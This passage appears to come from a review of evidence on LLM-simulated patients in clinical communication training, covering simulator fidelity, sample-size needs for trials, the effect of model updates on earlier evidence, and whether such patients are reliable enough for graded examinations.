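Much of the evaluation of generated dialogue focuses on realism, on the assumption that trainees learn more from a more realistic patient. In 2012, Norman, Dore and Grierson examined a similar assumption about simulation equipment. They reviewed 24 studies that compared high-fidelity with low-fidelity simulators for skills such as listening to the heart, surgery and managing complex cases. *Crisis Team Management in a Scarce Resource Setting* reports that they found no difference in outcomes. The Cambodian children's hospital in that paper chose low-fidelity simulation to teach teamwork because an advanced simulator could cost over $60,000.

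Hamstra and colleagues offered an explanation in 2014. They distinguished a simulator's physical resemblance to the real thing from its functional task alignment, meaning that it responds to the trainee's actions as the task requires. *Using clinical simulation to study how to improve quality and safety* illustrates this with chicken breasts, which doctors use to practise inserting a needle into a blood vessel under ultrasound. A chicken breast doesn't look like a patient, but it behaves like human tissue on the ultrasound screen.

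Later work mostly supports them. *The continuum of simulator-based maritime training and education* describes a debate across several industries and concludes that learning doesn't rise steadily with fidelity and that high fidelity may make trainees overconfident. *Simulation-based education in urology* adds that too much realism can overload beginners. However, anaesthetists and intensive-care nurses interviewed for *Authentic roles matter* (2026) felt they could better apply training that took place in their own workplace with familiar equipment. The interviews didn't measure this effect, but familiar surroundings may well matter more to experienced teams than to beginners.

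Dialogue is the task in a simulated consultation, unlike in needle training, so evaluators can't treat it as a surface detail. But Hamstra's distinction between physical resemblance and function still applies within the dialogue. Saying "um" as often as a real patient is closer to physical resemblance, while becoming more open after the trainee listens well is functional. A functional failure seems to have caused the trouble in the trial by Louie's team, where the simulated patients didn't respond to empathy.

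SOPHIE's results fit this reading. Participants rated the character only 3.4 out of 5 for realism, and some called it "creepy". It used phrases such as "Thank you for allowing me to express my emotions". Participants still improved, and they rated the feedback 4.7 out of 5. This comparison doesn't show that realism is unimportant, because SOPHIE and the counselling patients differed in almost everything else, including the skills taught and the tests.

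No published trial seems to have varied the quality of the dialogue while keeping everything else the same. Louie's team varied the feedback, and Borckardt's team varied the format. A trial that did this would give two groups the same cases, feedback and practice time, but with simulated patients that differ in one way, such as whether they respond to empathy. Both groups would then take the same test with human actors.

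Such a trial would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations, researchers need roughly 16/*d*² people in each group. Detecting an effect as large as feedback's effect on empathy (0.72) takes about 31 people per group. If better dialogue improved skills by 0.2 standard deviations beyond what practice and feedback already achieve, the trial would need 400 per group, far more than any of the trials above. A small trial that found no difference would be weak evidence that dialogue quality doesn't matter.

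### Rare errors in a successful trial

A trial measures the average effect on a group, which can be positive even if a few trainees learn something false. Suppose four of the 125 students in Lavigne's simulator group had heard Maria say that food eased her gallstone pain, and each lost two exam points as a result. The group's average would fall by 8/125, or about 0.06 points, which is too little to notice beside a gain of 0.7. Even that loss would appear only if the exam included a patient with gallstones.

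Average scores were higher in the trial by Borckardt's team, but the dialogue could still have contained occasional false statements. A course director therefore needs a trial to decide whether a simulator is useful and a separate check of the transcripts to decide whether its errors are tolerable.

### When the model changes

Trials of LLM patients take so long to publish that the software is often out of date by the time the results appear. Lavigne's team finished its trial in January 2024 and published it in July 2025. Haut's team finished in December 2024 and published in October 2026. Its system, SOPHIE, ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was already old when the trial began.

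A newer LLM may make the simulator better or worse for training. The simulated patient might contradict the case sheet less often but also give in more readily. If the patients in the counselling trial became more willing to accept suggestions, novices might stop learning to hold back, even if every fact the patients gave was correct. Haut and colleagues warn that suppliers can update or withdraw online models, which makes exact replication difficult. They designed SOPHIE's response templates to reduce its dependence on one LLM, but have not tested it with others. Running a model on the university's own computers would keep the version fixed, but the university would have to pay for hardware and maintenance.

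Developers also change the rest of the system. Wang's team kept the LLM and its instructions constant throughout the trial, but later versions of the simulator have voice, video and an automatic assessment of the learner. A trial with these additions could get a good result where the first was inconclusive, so updates make negative evidence weaker as well as positive evidence. In *Using AI to build confidence in health communication* (Carl, 2026), pharmacy students at the University of Georgia reported more confidence after typing to four patients played by ChatGPT. The teachers have since added speech and optional time limits, and removed the cap on the number of messages.

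Evaluators can't realistically repeat a learning trial after every update, but they can keep a fixed set of trainee questions, including clumsy and rude ones, and put each question to the old and new versions several times. They can then compare errors, disclosure and especially the behaviour that the training relies on, such as resisting suggestions. The earlier trial is still reasonable evidence if that behaviour is unchanged, but evaluators need new evidence of learning if it has changed or if the developers have replaced the feedback.

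### Practice and graded examinations

For ungraded practice, a teacher needs evidence that students gain more from the simulator than from what they would otherwise do with the time, and that someone can correct the errors most likely to mislead them. The trial by Lavigne's team comes close to providing this evidence, although it would have been more useful if the other students had spent the same time practising with classmates.

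An examination doesn't have to teach anything, but its scores have to reflect the candidate's ability rather than which version of the patient they happened to get. Some schools already use LLM patients in examinations. *Voices of Innovation* describes a nursing examination in the United Arab Emirates in which students spoke to a simulated mental health patient, drawn at random from a pool of cases, and examiners scored them with a rubric. Random assignment prevents favouritism, but a student can still get a harder case than others, or a less forthcoming version of the same patient.

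If a simulated patient lowered everyone's score equally, as the Chiba averages might suggest, the school could simply lower the pass mark. This would not help if different students did well with each kind of patient. Yanagita and Uehara's figures allow a rough check. The scores had a standard deviation of 1.7 with both patients, and the reported *t* value of 3.7 implies that the differences between each student's two scores had a standard deviation of

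1.24 × √48 / 3.7 = 2.32

The correlation between the two sets of scores is then

(1.7² + 1.7² − 2.32²) / (2 × 1.7²) = 0.07

So a student's score with GPT-4o barely predicted the same student's score with the human patient. With 48 students, the true correlation could be around 0.35, and the students may have been too similar in ability for either test to rank them well. They also met each case twice, and improvement the second time would lower the correlation. Scores with two different human patients may also agree poorly. Until someone measures that agreement, these results give a school little reason to treat a typed LLM interview as a substitute for an examination with an actor.

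Examiners don't need to recruit students to test whether the software makes marks inconsistent. They could run the same scripted interview with the simulated patient 50 times and mark each transcript with the examination rubric. Because the questions would be identical, any variation in the marks would come from the software or the marking. If the same script sometimes passed and sometimes failed, the simulated patient might still be useful for practice, but the school shouldn't use it to grade anyone.
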